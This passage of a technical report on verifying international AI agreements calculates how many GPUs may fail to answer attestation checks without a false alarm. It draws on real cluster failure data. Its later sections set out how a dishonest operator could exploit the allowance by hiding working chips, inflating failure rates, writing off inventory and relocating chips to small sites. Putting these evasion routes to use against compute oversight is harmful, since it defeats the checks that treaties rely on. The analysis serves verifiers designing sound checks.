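If each of the 13 failures had taken out a whole node for five days, an average of 1.2 of the 63 nodes (1.9%) would have been out of service. In Lablup's records, training sessions that needed 60 working nodes were running about 96.6% of the time, so more than three nodes can't have been out at once for much more than the remaining 3.4%. In one case, nodes were late rejoining the pool of available machines after a replacement because the GPU licences had not been renewed.

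The main field data for 72-GPU racks come from an operator, Reflection AI. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run on 6,144 GB300 GPUs that took 20.2 days, excluding time when the company used the cluster for other purposes. The job recovered from an interruption 103 times, or about once per 29,000 GPU-hours, which is 1.75 times Meta's rate. Arfeen and colleagues had expected these racks to fail more often because they contain more components. The recovery rate is consistent with that, but some recoveries may have followed software faults, and one fault can cause several recoveries. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it had regained its normal speed. The median time until the job was running again was 9.7 minutes, but a broken part could have been out for much longer.

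In the new racks, a typical failure might also stop four GPUs from reporting instead of eight, because each node has four GPUs and the rack stays usable when a node needs repair. Reflection AI used 16 of the 18 nodes in each rack and kept the other two as spares running less urgent work. The spares are 11% of the GPUs and would report normally. Halving the GPUs lost per failure would cut the outage fraction from 1.5% to 0.75%, at Meta's hardware failure rate and with five-day repairs.

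Faults that affect the whole rack could cancel most of this gain. Suppose that one hardware failure in 20 shut down all 72 GPUs for five days and the other 19 shut down only one node each. The average failure would then take 7.4 GPUs out of service, and the outage fraction would be 1.4%.

### New clusters and changing failure rates

The highest outage fraction in this evidence comes from a cluster that had just opened. *SIGMA* (2025), a report from Microsoft Research, covers between 1,688 and 2,144 accelerators of a new type from March to early August 2025. In the first month, 13.7% of accelerator capacity was unavailable. Over the next four months, the figure ranged from 1.0% to 3.9%. These are Microsoft's own figures, and its report gives two values for the last month, 1.7% in the text and 2.2% in a table.

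Microsoft's data also provide a test of the formula. In the early phase the cluster had 5.52 disruptions a day, and returning a faulty node to service took 116 hours. If each disruption removed one node with eight accelerators (an assumption), about 27 nodes, or 214 accelerators, would have been out at once. That is 12.7% of 1,688, close to the 13.7% that Microsoft recorded. The match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the formula works reasonably well when its inputs come from the same cluster.

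At first, disruptions were about seven times as frequent per accelerator as in Meta's run, and repairs took nearly five days. Microsoft later automated much of the process and cut the time to about 12 hours. It could fall to about five hours if a healthy machine were always ready to take over. For attestation, though, a replacement helps only if it is on the declared inventory, because the broken machine is still out of service.

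Some of the unavailable accelerators could probably have reported too, because a node needs power during the testing it goes through before it returns to service. In March, this testing took 29 hours on average.

Rates also vary in clusters that are no longer new. Arfeen and colleagues cite a study of 16,000 A100 GPUs in which the failure rate varied sevenfold over time. They also model a cluster with three times Meta's failure rate. At that rate, with five-day repairs, 0.56% of chips would be out if only the failed GPU stops reporting, and 4.5% if its whole node does. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM figure of 2–5% hardware failures per month, many of which needed repair by the vendor. If those percentages refer to nodes, IBM's rate is well below Meta's, which is about 9% of eight-GPU nodes per month.

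Some of the apparent variation comes from counting different things:

| Cluster | Event counted | GPU-hours per event |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 run, 16,384 GPUs | Unexpected interruptions | 51,000 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | GPU hardware failures | 51,000 |
| Reflection AI, 6,144 GPUs | Job recoveries | 29,000 |
| *SIGMA*, more than 1,600 new accelerators | System disruptions | 7,000 |
| *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*, 918 GPUs | Restarts of serving software | 480 |

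The rates differ by a factor of more than 100. A verifier that asked operators for their "failure rate" without defining a failure could get any of these numbers. Meta, Lablup, Reflection AI and Microsoft also each counted events on clusters they ran or helped to run, which matters more once operators with high counts get a larger allowance.

### Many chips out at once

The number of accelerators out of service can rise far above the average on days when hundreds fail together. *LUMEN* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures in AI services, lists host crashes, power events and planned reboots among the causes that disable every GPU on a node at once. Reflection AI reports a larger failure, in which one fault took down several 72-GPU racks while the company was using about 10,500 GPUs for another stage of training. If "several" means three, that fault removed 216 GPUs, about 2% of the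 total. Three such racks would be 21% of a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, 1.3% of one of 16,384 and 0.2% of one of 100,000.

Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days. Network problems caused three, file-system errors two, and maintenance two. The remaining one followed a tornado that made the power supply fluctuate. None resulted from a GPU error, so even perfect data on GPU failures would not have predicted them.

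GPUs can sometimes still report during a system-wide outage. If the file system fails, jobs stop but the GPUs can probably still sign reports. A power cut, reboot or network failure can stop all of them from reporting. Cui and colleagues mention urgent security updates to GPU drivers as one reason for rebooting an entire system, so good security practice can also leave every GPU temporarily unable to report.

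Delta's eight outages occurred once every 107 days on average. If each had stopped the entire system from reporting for 12 hours, they would have added 0.47 percentage points to the average outage fraction, almost as much as the 0.5% that Cui and colleagues measured for its nodes. But a verifier would have seen only the usual repairs for more than 100 days and then no reports at all for half a day, rather than an extra 0.47% of the chips missing at any moment.

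## Setting an allowance that an honest cluster can meet

An allowance equal to the average number of failures would be far too small. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run and with five-day repairs, a cluster of 1,024 GPUs has about two failures awaiting repair on average, but about 30% of the time it has three or more. An honest operator with room for only two would fail almost every third check. A verifier can find a workable number in four steps:

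1. Estimate the outage fraction, preferably from the cluster's own repair records.
2. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, meaning how often an honest cluster may fail.
3. Compute the smallest allowance that keeps false alarms at or below that rate.
4. Apply the allowance to past outage records and count how many honest days would have failed.

ByteDance does something similar to decide how many spare machines to keep ready for a training job. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), the company estimates each machine's daily failure rate from past data, models simultaneous failures with a binomial distribution, and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases. A job on 128 or 256 machines gets two spares, a job on 512 gets three, and a job on 1,024 gets four. Running out of spares only delays the job, so the company can accept a 1% risk. A verifier would probably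 want a lower risk, since a false alarm can look like a treaty violation.

### From an average to an allowance

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible number of events when the events are independent and have a steady average rate. If m failures are awaiting repair on average, the probability that exactly k are awaiting repair at a given moment is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

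Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The formula works even if some repairs take an hour and others a month, as long as failures are independent and broken machines don't have to wait for technicians or parts. The binomial distribution gives nearly the same results when each machine is rarely broken.

For the 1,024-GPU cluster, m is 1.9. Adding up the probabilities shows that more than eight failures coincide about once in 5,700 checks, and more than nine about once in 30,000. If the verifier tolerates one false alarm per 10,000 attestations, eight is slightly too few, so the allowance is nine failures. The same calculation gives the allowances for the larger clusters:

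| Cluster | Average failures at once | Allowance in failures | Allowance if only the failed GPU is silent | Allowance if its eight-GPU node is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 GPUs | 1.9 | 9 | 9 GPUs (0.88%) | 72 GPUs (7.0%) |
| 16,384 GPUs | 30.7 | 53 | 53 GPUs (0.32%) | 424 GPUs (2.6%) |
| 100,000 GPUs | 187 | 240 | 240 GPUs (0.24%) | 1,920 GPUs (1.9%) |

The last column is eight times the one before it because the number of failures is the same but each one silences eight GPUs. Applying the Poisson formula to individual GPUs would make the allowance too low. If whole nodes stop reporting, the 1,024-GPU cluster has about 15 silent GPUs on average, and the formula with m = 15.3 gives an allowance of 32. That covers only four nodes, and an honest cluster has five or more nodes out about 4.5% of the time, which is more than 400 times the target false-alarm rate.

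There is a shortcut for anyone without a Poisson calculator: take the average and add a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from the average. In a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation is the square root of m. For one false alarm in 10,000 the multiple is 3.72, so

allowance ≈ m + 3.72 × √m

This gives 7.1, 51.3 and 238.1 failures for the three clusters, each about two too low. The shortcut assumes a symmetrical bell curve, but high counts are somewhat more common in a Poisson distribution. Adding two and rounding to the nearest whole number corrects the error here. The correction matters most in the small cluster, where an allowance of seven would cause a false alarm about once in 1,200 checks.

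These figures depend on the estimate of m, which can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, and a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. If each server has eight GPUs, the second rate is 2.8 times the first. With five-day repairs, and with hardware causing 78% of interruptions as it did in the smaller job, 100,000 GPUs would need an allowance of 154 failures at the lower rate and 380 at the higher. An honest operator with the higher rate and an allowance of 240 would fail practically every check.

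### How many false alarms to accept

The false-alarm rate has a much smaller effect on the allowance, at least in large clusters:

| False-alarm rate per check | 1,024 GPUs | 16,384 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 4 failures | 40 | 210 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 44 | 220 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 49 | 231 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 53 | 240 |

Factories face a comparable choice when they inspect parts from a supplier. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on such inspections, defines the producer's risk as the probability of rejecting a batch of the agreed quality, and gives 5% as the standard value. Part of that risk comes from inspecting only a sample, which may by chance contain unusually many bad parts. A verifier that challenges every chip on the inventory has no sampling error, but an honest cluster can still have unusually many chips fail to report on a given day.

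A 5% risk of a false alarm may be fine for a factory, where the usual penalty is a returned batch. At that rate, an honest cluster checked daily would face about 18 false alarms a year. Whether a failed attestation leads to a second check, an inspection or a penalty is a separate policy choice, but harsher consequences call for a lower false-alarm rate.

A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 per day adds up to about a 3.6% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.9999^365). This is an upper limit because it treats each day as independent, whereas a GPU that takes five days to repair will miss several daily checks in a row. If every repair takes exactly five days, the 1,024-GPU cluster has about a one-in-four chance of failing again the day after a failure. If a quarter of failing days continue the previous day's failure, the annual probability falls to about 2.7%.

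A verifier that oversees 100 such clusters should still expect up to three or four failing days a year among them, even if all the operators are honest. Small increases in the allowances would reduce that number. To keep one honest cluster's annual probability of a failing day below 1%, the probability of failing each daily check must be about one in 36,500, which raises the three allowances to 10, 55 and 245 failures.

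Repeating the check immediately does little to identify honest operators, since a GPU that has failed will probably still be down an hour later. Repeating it a week later is more informative, because most five-day repairs will have finished by then.

### Testing the allowance on past records

The last step is to test the allowance against every day in the cluster's records, but a year without a false alarm proves little. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000, a verifier would need about 30,000 independent days without a false alarm, which is 82 years. Pooling the records of 100 similar clusters would cut this to ten months.

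With a single cluster, it makes more sense to test a lower threshold that an honest cluster should cross fairly often. According to the table, a 100,000-GPU cluster should have more than 210 simultaneous failures on at most about 18 days a year. If it exceeds 210 on 60 days, either the estimated average is too low or the failures aren't independent, and an allowance of 240 would be unsafe in both cases.

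The verifier should also compare the variance (the standard deviation squared) of the daily failure count with the average count. The two are equal in a Poisson distribution, so a variance well above the average means that bad days are worse than the formula predicts.

The distribution widens when failures happen together. A few unreliable nodes, like those in Lablup's cluster, don't widen it by themselves. If they fail independently of each other, the total still varies about as much as a Poisson count, or slightly less.

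*Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) shows how to separate the two effects, using 13,224 disk failures over three years at Backblaze, a storage company. Backblaze groups its disks in "vaults", typically of about 1,200. Some vaults may have higher failure rates than others, and failures within a vault may also cluster in time. To isolate the clustering, the analysis multiplies the expected failures in each vault by that vault's ratio of observed to expected failures. Any variation that remains can't come from some vaults having higher overall failure rates. A verifier could do the same with racks of GPUs.

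The records also need to include planned downtime. Ford, Labelle and colleagues studied Google's storage machines for a year and note in *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* that other studies have often overlooked such downtime. In one of the storage clusters, planned reboots caused most of the unavailability. A repair log that lists only broken parts would omit these reboots, making the allowance too small.

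For a new cluster, the verifier has no records to test against. A simulator such as *AIReSim* can help by modelling random failures separately from the recurring ones that a few bad servers cause, but the accuracy of its results depends on the accuracy of the failure rates entered.

### Keeping idle chips reporting

An operator can reduce the allowance it needs without changing the false-alarm rate. The largest reduction comes from having healthy GPUs report even when their node is out of service. If the seven healthy GPUs in each faulty node always reported, the 1,024-GPU cluster would need an allowance of nine GPUs instead of 72.

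Software often stops giving a node jobs without turning it off. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on training a family of language models, describes a scheduling system that "cordons" a node if it fails a simple calculation before a job, giving it no more jobs and flagging it for repair. Investigating errors can also keep a powered node idle. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and finding the causes took several hours to several days.

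Spare machines need a rule too. ByteDance tests its spares, loads their software and then puts them into a low-power sleep. If such spares are on the declared inventory, the operator would have to wake them for each challenge. This would use some electricity, but it is better than adding every sleeping spare to the allowance.

Some working GPUs can't report. A GPU has no independent connection to the outside, so it needs its server to pass on its report. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, two of the five certificates that a verifier checks come from the GPU and the other three come from NVIDIA's driver on the server. A verifier could keep copies of those three, but the GPU still can't answer if the server has lost power or its operating system has crashed. The reduction from 72 to nine is therefore a best case. How close an operator gets to it depends on how long its technicians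 have to keep the power off.

### Lengthening the reporting window

A longer reporting window keeps short outages from counting as failures to report, because a chip that returns before the window closes can still report. If an outage lasts D hours and the window lasts W hours, the chip counts as missing only if the outage covers the entire window. The verifier can therefore replace the repair time in the outage formula with D − W, or with zero if W is longer than D.

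A window of a few minutes is long enough for most interruptions to end. Fewer than 10% of the outages that Ford and colleagues recorded lasted more than 15 minutes, and Google's storage system typically waited that long before rebuilding the data from a silent machine. But short outages contribute little to the number of chips missing at any moment. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of the Delta supercomputer, found that the longest-lasting 5% of GPU errors accounted for 91% of the GPU time lost to errors. Failed nodes at Delta returned to service after 0.3 hours on average, but draining, maintenance and rebooting could take up to 48 hours.

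A reporting window of several hours can greatly reduce the allowance if it is long enough to cover a node repair. In the earlier repair example, the node is off for 12 hours and its faulty GPU is missing for 14 days. With an almost instant deadline, a cluster of 1,024 GPUs would have 6.7 missing GPUs on average but need an allowance of 33, because several nodes might be under repair at the same time. With a 12-hour window, the seven healthy GPUs always return in time. The average falls only to 5.2, but the allowance falls to 16 because the remaining absences are single GPUs. If the whole node failed to report for five days instead, the same window would reduce the average by only 10%.

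The window should at least be longer than a reboot. An operator that updates 100,000 GPUs by rebooting 1% of them at a time keeps 1,000 GPUs from reporting during each reboot, about four times the allowance of 240. With a five-minute window and ten-minute reboots, an honest operator could fail any check that took place during an update.

A longer window also gives a dishonest operator more time. Each chip has to answer only once, so an operator with a 12-hour window could use altered firmware until the challenge arrives, then restore the approved version and report. It might also have time to bring back a server from another building. The verifier has to wait up to 12 hours for a result, and it learns only that each chip was present and in order at some point during that time.

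Two deadlines would limit this drawback. All chips would have to answer within a few minutes, and any that didn't would have 12 hours to appear. In the example, the allowance would be 33 GPUs at the first deadline and 16 at the second. Since the cluster could now fail at either deadline, the false-alarm rate could reach two in 10,000. The verifier would also have a list of late chips and could ask about any that are late every week.

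### Repairing faster

Faster repair reduces the average number of failures at any one time in direct proportion, but the allowance falls more slowly. If every repair took 12 hours instead of five days, roughly the improvement at Microsoft's SIGMA cluster, the allowances for the three clusters would fall from 9, 53 and 240 failures to 3, 11 and 37. The smallest cluster's allowance would fall only to a third with repairs ten times as fast, because chance variation makes up most of it.

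Removing unreliable chips also reduces the allowance an honest cluster needs. In *Story of Two GPUs*, leaving out the worst GPUs for each type of error raised the average time between errors from 67 to 190 node-hours. Not every error takes a GPU out of service, so the allowance would probably fall by less than a factor of three.

An honest operator already has good reason to do both, because idle GPUs are expensive. Faster repair also reduces the number of chips that a dishonest operator can plausibly claim are broken and, unlike a longer window, doesn't weaken the check.

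### Faults that silence many chips at once

The Poisson calculation assumes that failures are independent. But GPUs in a data centre share switches, power supplies and cooling, so a single fault can stop many of them from reporting. The allowances in the table are too small to cover such faults.

The most detailed evidence comes from Google's storage machines, although it predates today's AI clusters. Ford and colleagues defined a burst as a series of failures, each beginning within two minutes of the one before. They found that 37% of failures were part of a burst of two or more machines. They estimated that an unrelated failure had only an 8% chance of landing in a burst by coincidence. The large bursts mostly involved shared racks, and only 3% of bursts with at least ten machines had every machine in a different rack. Some large bursts followed power cuts, and others resulted from software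 updates that rebooted machines one after another.

Smaller shared faults occur within a GPU node. In *Story of Two GPUs*, 16% of nearly 3,000 errors in the links between GPUs affected two or more GPUs in the same node, and 35 errors affected all eight.

Counts of interruptions tend to understate the effect of shared faults, because a job stops once whether a fault keeps one server or 30 from reporting. In the Meta job that Salpekar and colleagues describe, switches, cables and cooling caused only 5.6% of interruptions, but that figure doesn't show how many servers each fault affected.

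A rough calculation shows how much rare faults can matter. Borrill cites a figure from Alibaba, where 0.051% of the switches that connect a rack's servers have a critical error or crash each month. In ByteDance's planning, a switch failure takes out 32 machines, which would be 256 GPUs at eight per machine. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 390 such switches and one failure every five months. If each failure silenced its GPUs for 12 hours, the cluster would exceed the allowance of 240 about 0.3% of the time. One rare kind of fault would thus raise the false-alarm rate from one in 10,000 to about one in 300. (Alibaba connects each server to two switches, which prevents most of this, and reports that travel over a separate management network wouldn't depend on these switches at all.)

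The verifier can adjust the formula for shared faults if it knows how many GPUs each fault silences. Call this number s. The variance of the number of missing GPUs is then larger than the average by a factor of

average of s² ÷ average of s

This factor is 1 if every failure stops one GPU from reporting and 8 if every failure stops a node of eight. In the earlier example of 72-GPU racks, where one failure in 20 shuts down a whole rack, the factor is 37, although the average failure stops only 7.4 GPUs from reporting. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs in these racks would have about 1,390 missing on average and need an allowance of about 2,360. The same number of GPUs in older eight-GPU nodes would have about 1,500 missing on average but need an allowance of only about 1,920. A verifier that knew only the outage fraction would wrongly give the rack cluster the smaller allowance.

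Faster repair helps less against shared faults, because 256 GPUs still stop reporting at the same moment. In a model of stored data from *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (2010), cutting recovery time by 90% reduces unavailability by only 6% when correlated failures are included. That figure measures lost access to files with several copies, so it doesn't transfer directly to a count of missing chips.

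### A wider allowance or a declared outage

A verifier could widen the allowance until it covers shared faults. This is easy to administer, and nobody has to judge an operator's explanation. It works reasonably well for small shared faults that happen often, such as a node failure that stops eight GPUs from reporting.

Raising the allowance to cover large faults is not worthwhile. To cover one failed switch on top of ordinary single-GPU failures, the 1,024-GPU cluster would need an allowance of 265 GPUs, or 26% of its inventory. That allowance would apply every day, but with four switches at Alibaba's failure rate, the cluster would need it only about once in 40 years. A power cut can stop every GPU from reporting, and an allowance of 100% would mean that no GPU ever had to report.

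The alternative is a separate procedure for large outages. ByteDance plans for failures in a similar way. It uses the 99% rule to decide how many spares to keep for ordinary failures, and it treats the loss of all 32 machines on a switch as a "catastrophic" case that this number doesn't cover.

Under such a procedure, the operator would tell the verifier within a fixed time which chips had stopped reporting, why, and when they should return. The verifier would exclude those chips and apply an ordinary allowance to the rest. If a switch failure stopped 256 of 1,024 GPUs from reporting, the other 768 would still have to report, and the allowance for single-GPU failures would fall from nine to eight. An operator that missed the promised return date would fail the check.

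One way the verifier can test the explanation is to check where the missing chips are. Ford and colleagues score a burst of failures by counting the pairs of failed machines that share a rack. If five machines fail, four in one rack and one in another, the score is six. If two share a rack and the other three are each in a different one, the score is one. A high score is consistent with a rack fault, whereas one broken switch would be unlikely to produce missing chips scattered over 40 racks. A dishonest operator could still turn off a complete rack on purpose, so a pattern that fits the explanation makes it plausible but doesn't prove it.

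The procedure also needs a minimum event size and a limit on frequency. Without a minimum, an operator could declare every dead GPU a special event and never use its ordinary allowance. Delta's record suggests that three or four system-wide outages a year can be normal, but weekly declarations would be hard to believe. Planned maintenance is easier to handle because the operator can announce it in advance and the verifier can check the same chips just before and after.

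## What a violator can do within the allowance

An allowance large enough to spare honest operators from false alarms also lets a dishonest one withhold working chips from attestation. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, assumes that the operator is a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Such an operator can use the chips covered by the allowance without failing a check. How much this matters depends on how much computing those chips can do.

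### From missing chips to training runs

Researchers usually measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The time it needs is

days = operations in the run ÷ (chips × operations per chip per day × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the job actually achieves.

Shavit's table of training runs includes one of 9.9 × 10^24 operations, projected in 2023 for a future language model. He puts an H100 at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 per day. At that rate, the run would take about 115,000 H100-days, or 314 H100s running for a year.

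That figure is based on full utilisation, which is a cautious choice for a verifier, but real training jobs don't reach it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assume 50% when they estimate training costs on NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. At 50%, Shavit's run needs 628 H100s for a year. Faster chips would more than make up for the lower utilisation. Shavit considers a future chip three times as fast as an H100, and about 209 of those would finish the run in a year at 50%.

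The 100,000-GPU cluster needs an allowance of 240 if only failed GPUs go silent, and 1,920 if their whole nodes do. A flat 1% would be 1,000. If a violator could use every chip in the allowance, Shavit's run would take this many days:

| Chip and utilisation | 240 chips | 1,000 chips | 1,920 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 100% | 477 | 115 | 60 |
| H100, 50% | 955 | 229 | 119 |
| Three times an H100, 50% | 318 | 76 | 40 |

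Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times as many as Shavit's example. That run would take five and a half years on 1,920 of the faster chips, and 44 years on 240. Epoch AI also estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a violator confined to the allowance would keep falling further behind.

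Runs of several years make little sense anyway. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that pace, an operator with a fixed set of chips shouldn't start any run longer than about 11 months, because it would finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms. (Waiting w years shortens a run of T years to T ÷ 3^w. A short wait saves more time than it takes if T is above 1 ÷ ln 3, or 0.91 years.) Epoch AI's estimate of the longest worthwhile run also includes trends in hardware prices and training budgets.

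By this rule, 240 of the faster chips could just about complete Shavit's run, but an operator with 240 H100s would do better to wait. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that also restricts research on algorithms. The rule is weaker under such an agreement because an operator would gain less by waiting.

The same trend makes a fixed allowance more dangerous over time. A verifier that allows 240 missing chips this year would have to allow only 80 next year to hold a violator to the same capability, and there is no reason to expect breakdowns to fall by two-thirds in that time.

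### Which rule the violator would be breaking

Keeping a violator far behind the frontier doesn't help much if the rule forbids smaller training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four of them set an absolute limit on a training run, ranging from 10^24 operations in Scher and colleagues' draft to 10^27 in two others. Scher and colleagues also limit post-training (further training of an existing model) to 10^23 operations.

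With chips three times as fast as an H100 and 50% utilisation, the allowances compare with these limits as follows:

| Run | Operations | Time with 240 chips | Time with 1,920 chips | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training limit in the draft treaty | 10^23 | 3 days | 10 hours | 2 |
| Training limit in the draft treaty | 10^24 | 32 days | 4 days | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1, as estimated in the draft | 4 × 10^24 | 129 days | 16 days | 85 |
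| Shavit's example | 9.9 × 10^24 | 318 days | 40 days | 209 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 44 years | 5.5 years | 10,600 |
| Highest limit among the proposals | 10^27 | 88 years | 11 years | 21,100 |

The last column can help in choosing a goal quantity. If the limit is 10^27 operations, a violator would have to hide more than a fifth of the cluster for a year to reach it, so even an allowance of 1,920 is nearly harmless. If the limit is 10^24, about 21 hidden chips are enough. The cluster has 187 broken GPUs on an average day, so no quorum can both pass the honest operator and reliably catch 21 hidden chips. A verifier with such a low limit needs some other way to tell broken chips from hidden ones.

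Baker and colleagues avoid this difficulty by studying only "large-scale" computing, which they define as thousands of chips used for several months. They acknowledge that smaller violations may be hard to distinguish from statistical noise using methods based on sampling and approximation. An allowance of 240 accelerators is well below their scale, and one of 1,920 is close to it.

### How much of the allowance is free to use

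A violator can't use the entire allowance, because some of its chips really are broken. A simple correction is to subtract the average number of broken chips. With an allowance of 240 and an average of 187, that leaves 53 chips.

An operator that keeps repairing chips at the usual speed can't hide 53 without a high risk of failing checks. The number of broken chips varies from day to day, so a cluster with 53 hidden chips and an average of 187 broken ones would fail nearly half its checks. Hiding even 30 would make it fail about one check in 20. A covert adversary would find either risk unattractive.

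But the operator also controls maintenance. If it repairs faults in 12 hours instead of five days, the average number of broken GPUs falls from 187 to about 19, and more than 37 are broken on only about one day in 10,000. The operator can then hide 203 chips and fail no more often than the honest cluster for which the verifier set the allowance.

A looser allowance leaves more room even without faster repairs. With an allowance of 1,920, an operator that keeps the seven healthy GPUs in each faulty node reporting needs only 240 places for real faults and has 1,680 left. The table shows how many chips an operator could hide with a risk of failing any one check of at most about one in 10,000:

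| Allowance | Allowance minus average breakdowns | Only failed GPUs silent, five-day repairs | Only failed GPUs silent, 12-hour repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 53 | 0 | 203 |
| 1,000 | 813 | 760 | 963 |
| 1,920 | 420 | 1,680 | 1,883 |

The last row subtracts the average of about 1,500 GPUs that are out when whole nodes stop reporting. A verifier that relied on that subtraction would expect Shavit's run to take at least 182 days on the faster chips, but an operator with good maintenance could finish in 41 days.

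A violator has every reason to run its cluster well, so the verifier should compare the allowance with how few breakdowns a well-run cluster could have. Good maintenance isn't evidence of cheating, since honest operators benefit from it too.

The verifier could lower the allowance as repairs improve. This would remove the unused allowance, but it would also give operators a reason to conceal improvements, because each one would shrink their allowance. A schedule of reductions fixed in advance would avoid that problem, but it could cause more false alarms for operators whose repairs don't keep pace.

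### Failure figures that come from the operator

The operator usually has the only complete records of how often chips fail and how long repairs take, and it gains by overstating both. If the operator of the 100,000-GPU cluster reports twice the true failure rate, the calculated average rises from 187 to 374 and the allowance from 240 to about 450. The operator can then hide about 210 chips without speeding up any repairs. Claiming ten-day repairs instead of five-day ones has the same effect.

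A violator could double its reported failure rate without standing out, because the two rates that Salpekar and colleagues give for Meta differ by more than a factor of two. Exaggerating is even easier with new hardware, since other operators may not have run enough of it to know its true failure rate.

Honest operators also have a reason to exaggerate their expected breakdowns, because a larger allowance means fewer false alarms and has no downside for them. An inflated estimate is therefore weak evidence that an operator intends to cheat. But an honest operator that had claimed 374 breakdowns would later report about 187 missing chips on an average day, while a violator could hide enough working chips to match its forecast almost perfectly. A verifier that treats a close match as a sign of honesty would therefore trust the violator over the honest operator.

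The best protection is to take the failure rate from someone who doesn't benefit from a high one. For example, the manufacturer can count the faulty GPUs it receives under warranty, and a verifier that oversees many clusters can compare similar ones. Both sources are imperfect, because repair practices differ and operators could coordinate their claims, but they are harder to inflate than an operator's own log.

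### When dead chips leave the inventory

A quorum limits how many chips may be missing at once. It doesn't limit how many go missing over a year if the operator can remove dead chips from the declared inventory, because each removal frees a place in the allowance. The yearly total is

chips removed per year = places used × 365 ÷ days each chip stays on the list as missing

If a violator uses 50 places in the allowance, and the rules let it write off a chip after 30 days without a report, about 600 chips would leave the inventory in a year, though no more than 50 would be missing at any check.

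The monthly numbers understate how much computing a violator can do, because the earlier chips keep working as new ones arrive. Fifty of the faster chips would take more than four years to complete Shavit's run. If another 50 arrived every 30 days, the run would take about nine and a half months.

These losses would be hard to spot in the failure statistics. At the hardware failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 13,700 failures a year, and 600 more would raise the total by 4%. Shavit suggests an investigation when a large number of one owner's chips are lost or destroyed beyond recognition. That would catch a single loss of 600 chips but might miss 12 separate losses of 50.

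The verifier can't just forbid removals from the list. If one failure in 20 left a GPU beyond repair, an honest cluster of this size would accumulate about 680 dead GPUs a year. If they stayed on the list, they would use up the margin of 53 between the average number of missing reports and the allowance in about four weeks, and the cluster would then fail most of its checks.

Scher and colleagues address this in their draft treaty by counting a broken chip as functional until the treaty's technical body certifies its destruction. They also raise the possibility of buying broken chips so that nobody can repair them and use them elsewhere. The equivalent rule for a quorum would remove a chip from the inventory only after someone other than the operator had confirmed what happened to it.

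If that is impractical for every chip, the verifier can set a separate annual limit on unconfirmed removals. With a limit of 100, the hidden stock could grow by at most 100 chips a year through this route, however often the operator refilled the allowance. The verifier would still need the limit on chips missing at once, because the two limits control different quantities.

### Chips used on site and chips moved elsewhere

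A hidden chip has the same effect on the quorum whether it is still in its rack or has been taken out of the building, but the two cases give the violator different opportunities.

A chip left in its rack keeps its power, cooling and fast network connection, so the operator can use it at once and return it to declared work later. As long as dead chips must stay on the list, the allowance also caps this use. With 240 missing chips, the operator gets at most 87,600 chip-days in a year, slightly more than the 76,400 that Shavit's run needs on the faster chips.

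*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that a data centre show that it has too few unverified chip-hours for a violation. Allowing 240 accelerators to fail to report adds about 2.1 million unverified chip-hours a year.

Chips working on site also draw power and give off heat. But 240 chips are only 0.24% of a 100,000-GPU cluster, and Baker and colleagues expect that small deployments could fall within the margin of error of power meters and similar sensors. A physical inspection is more likely to find the chips, since they are still where the inventory places them.

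Once a chip has left the building, inspecting its old site can't show how it is being used, and the new site may be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how visible data centres of different sizes are, with size measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same computing power. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, a facility draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually detect, unless someone has tried to conceal it. At 1,000, its cooling units resemble those on hospitals and hotels. At 100, it fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance. One satellite-image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level.

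All the allowances for the largest cluster fall below that 10,000 mark. Even 1,920 of the faster chips are only 5,760 H100-equivalents. The quorum may therefore be the last good chance to notice that these chips are missing.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring known facilities remains workable even when the forbidden amount of computing is small, because the regime monitors each chip individually. An allowance qualifies this conclusion by exempting some chips from that monitoring. Scher and colleagues would prohibit more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and 240 of the faster chips equal 45 times that limit. Even the 1,024-GPU cluster's allowance of nine could exceed it, since nine of these chips equal 27 H100s.

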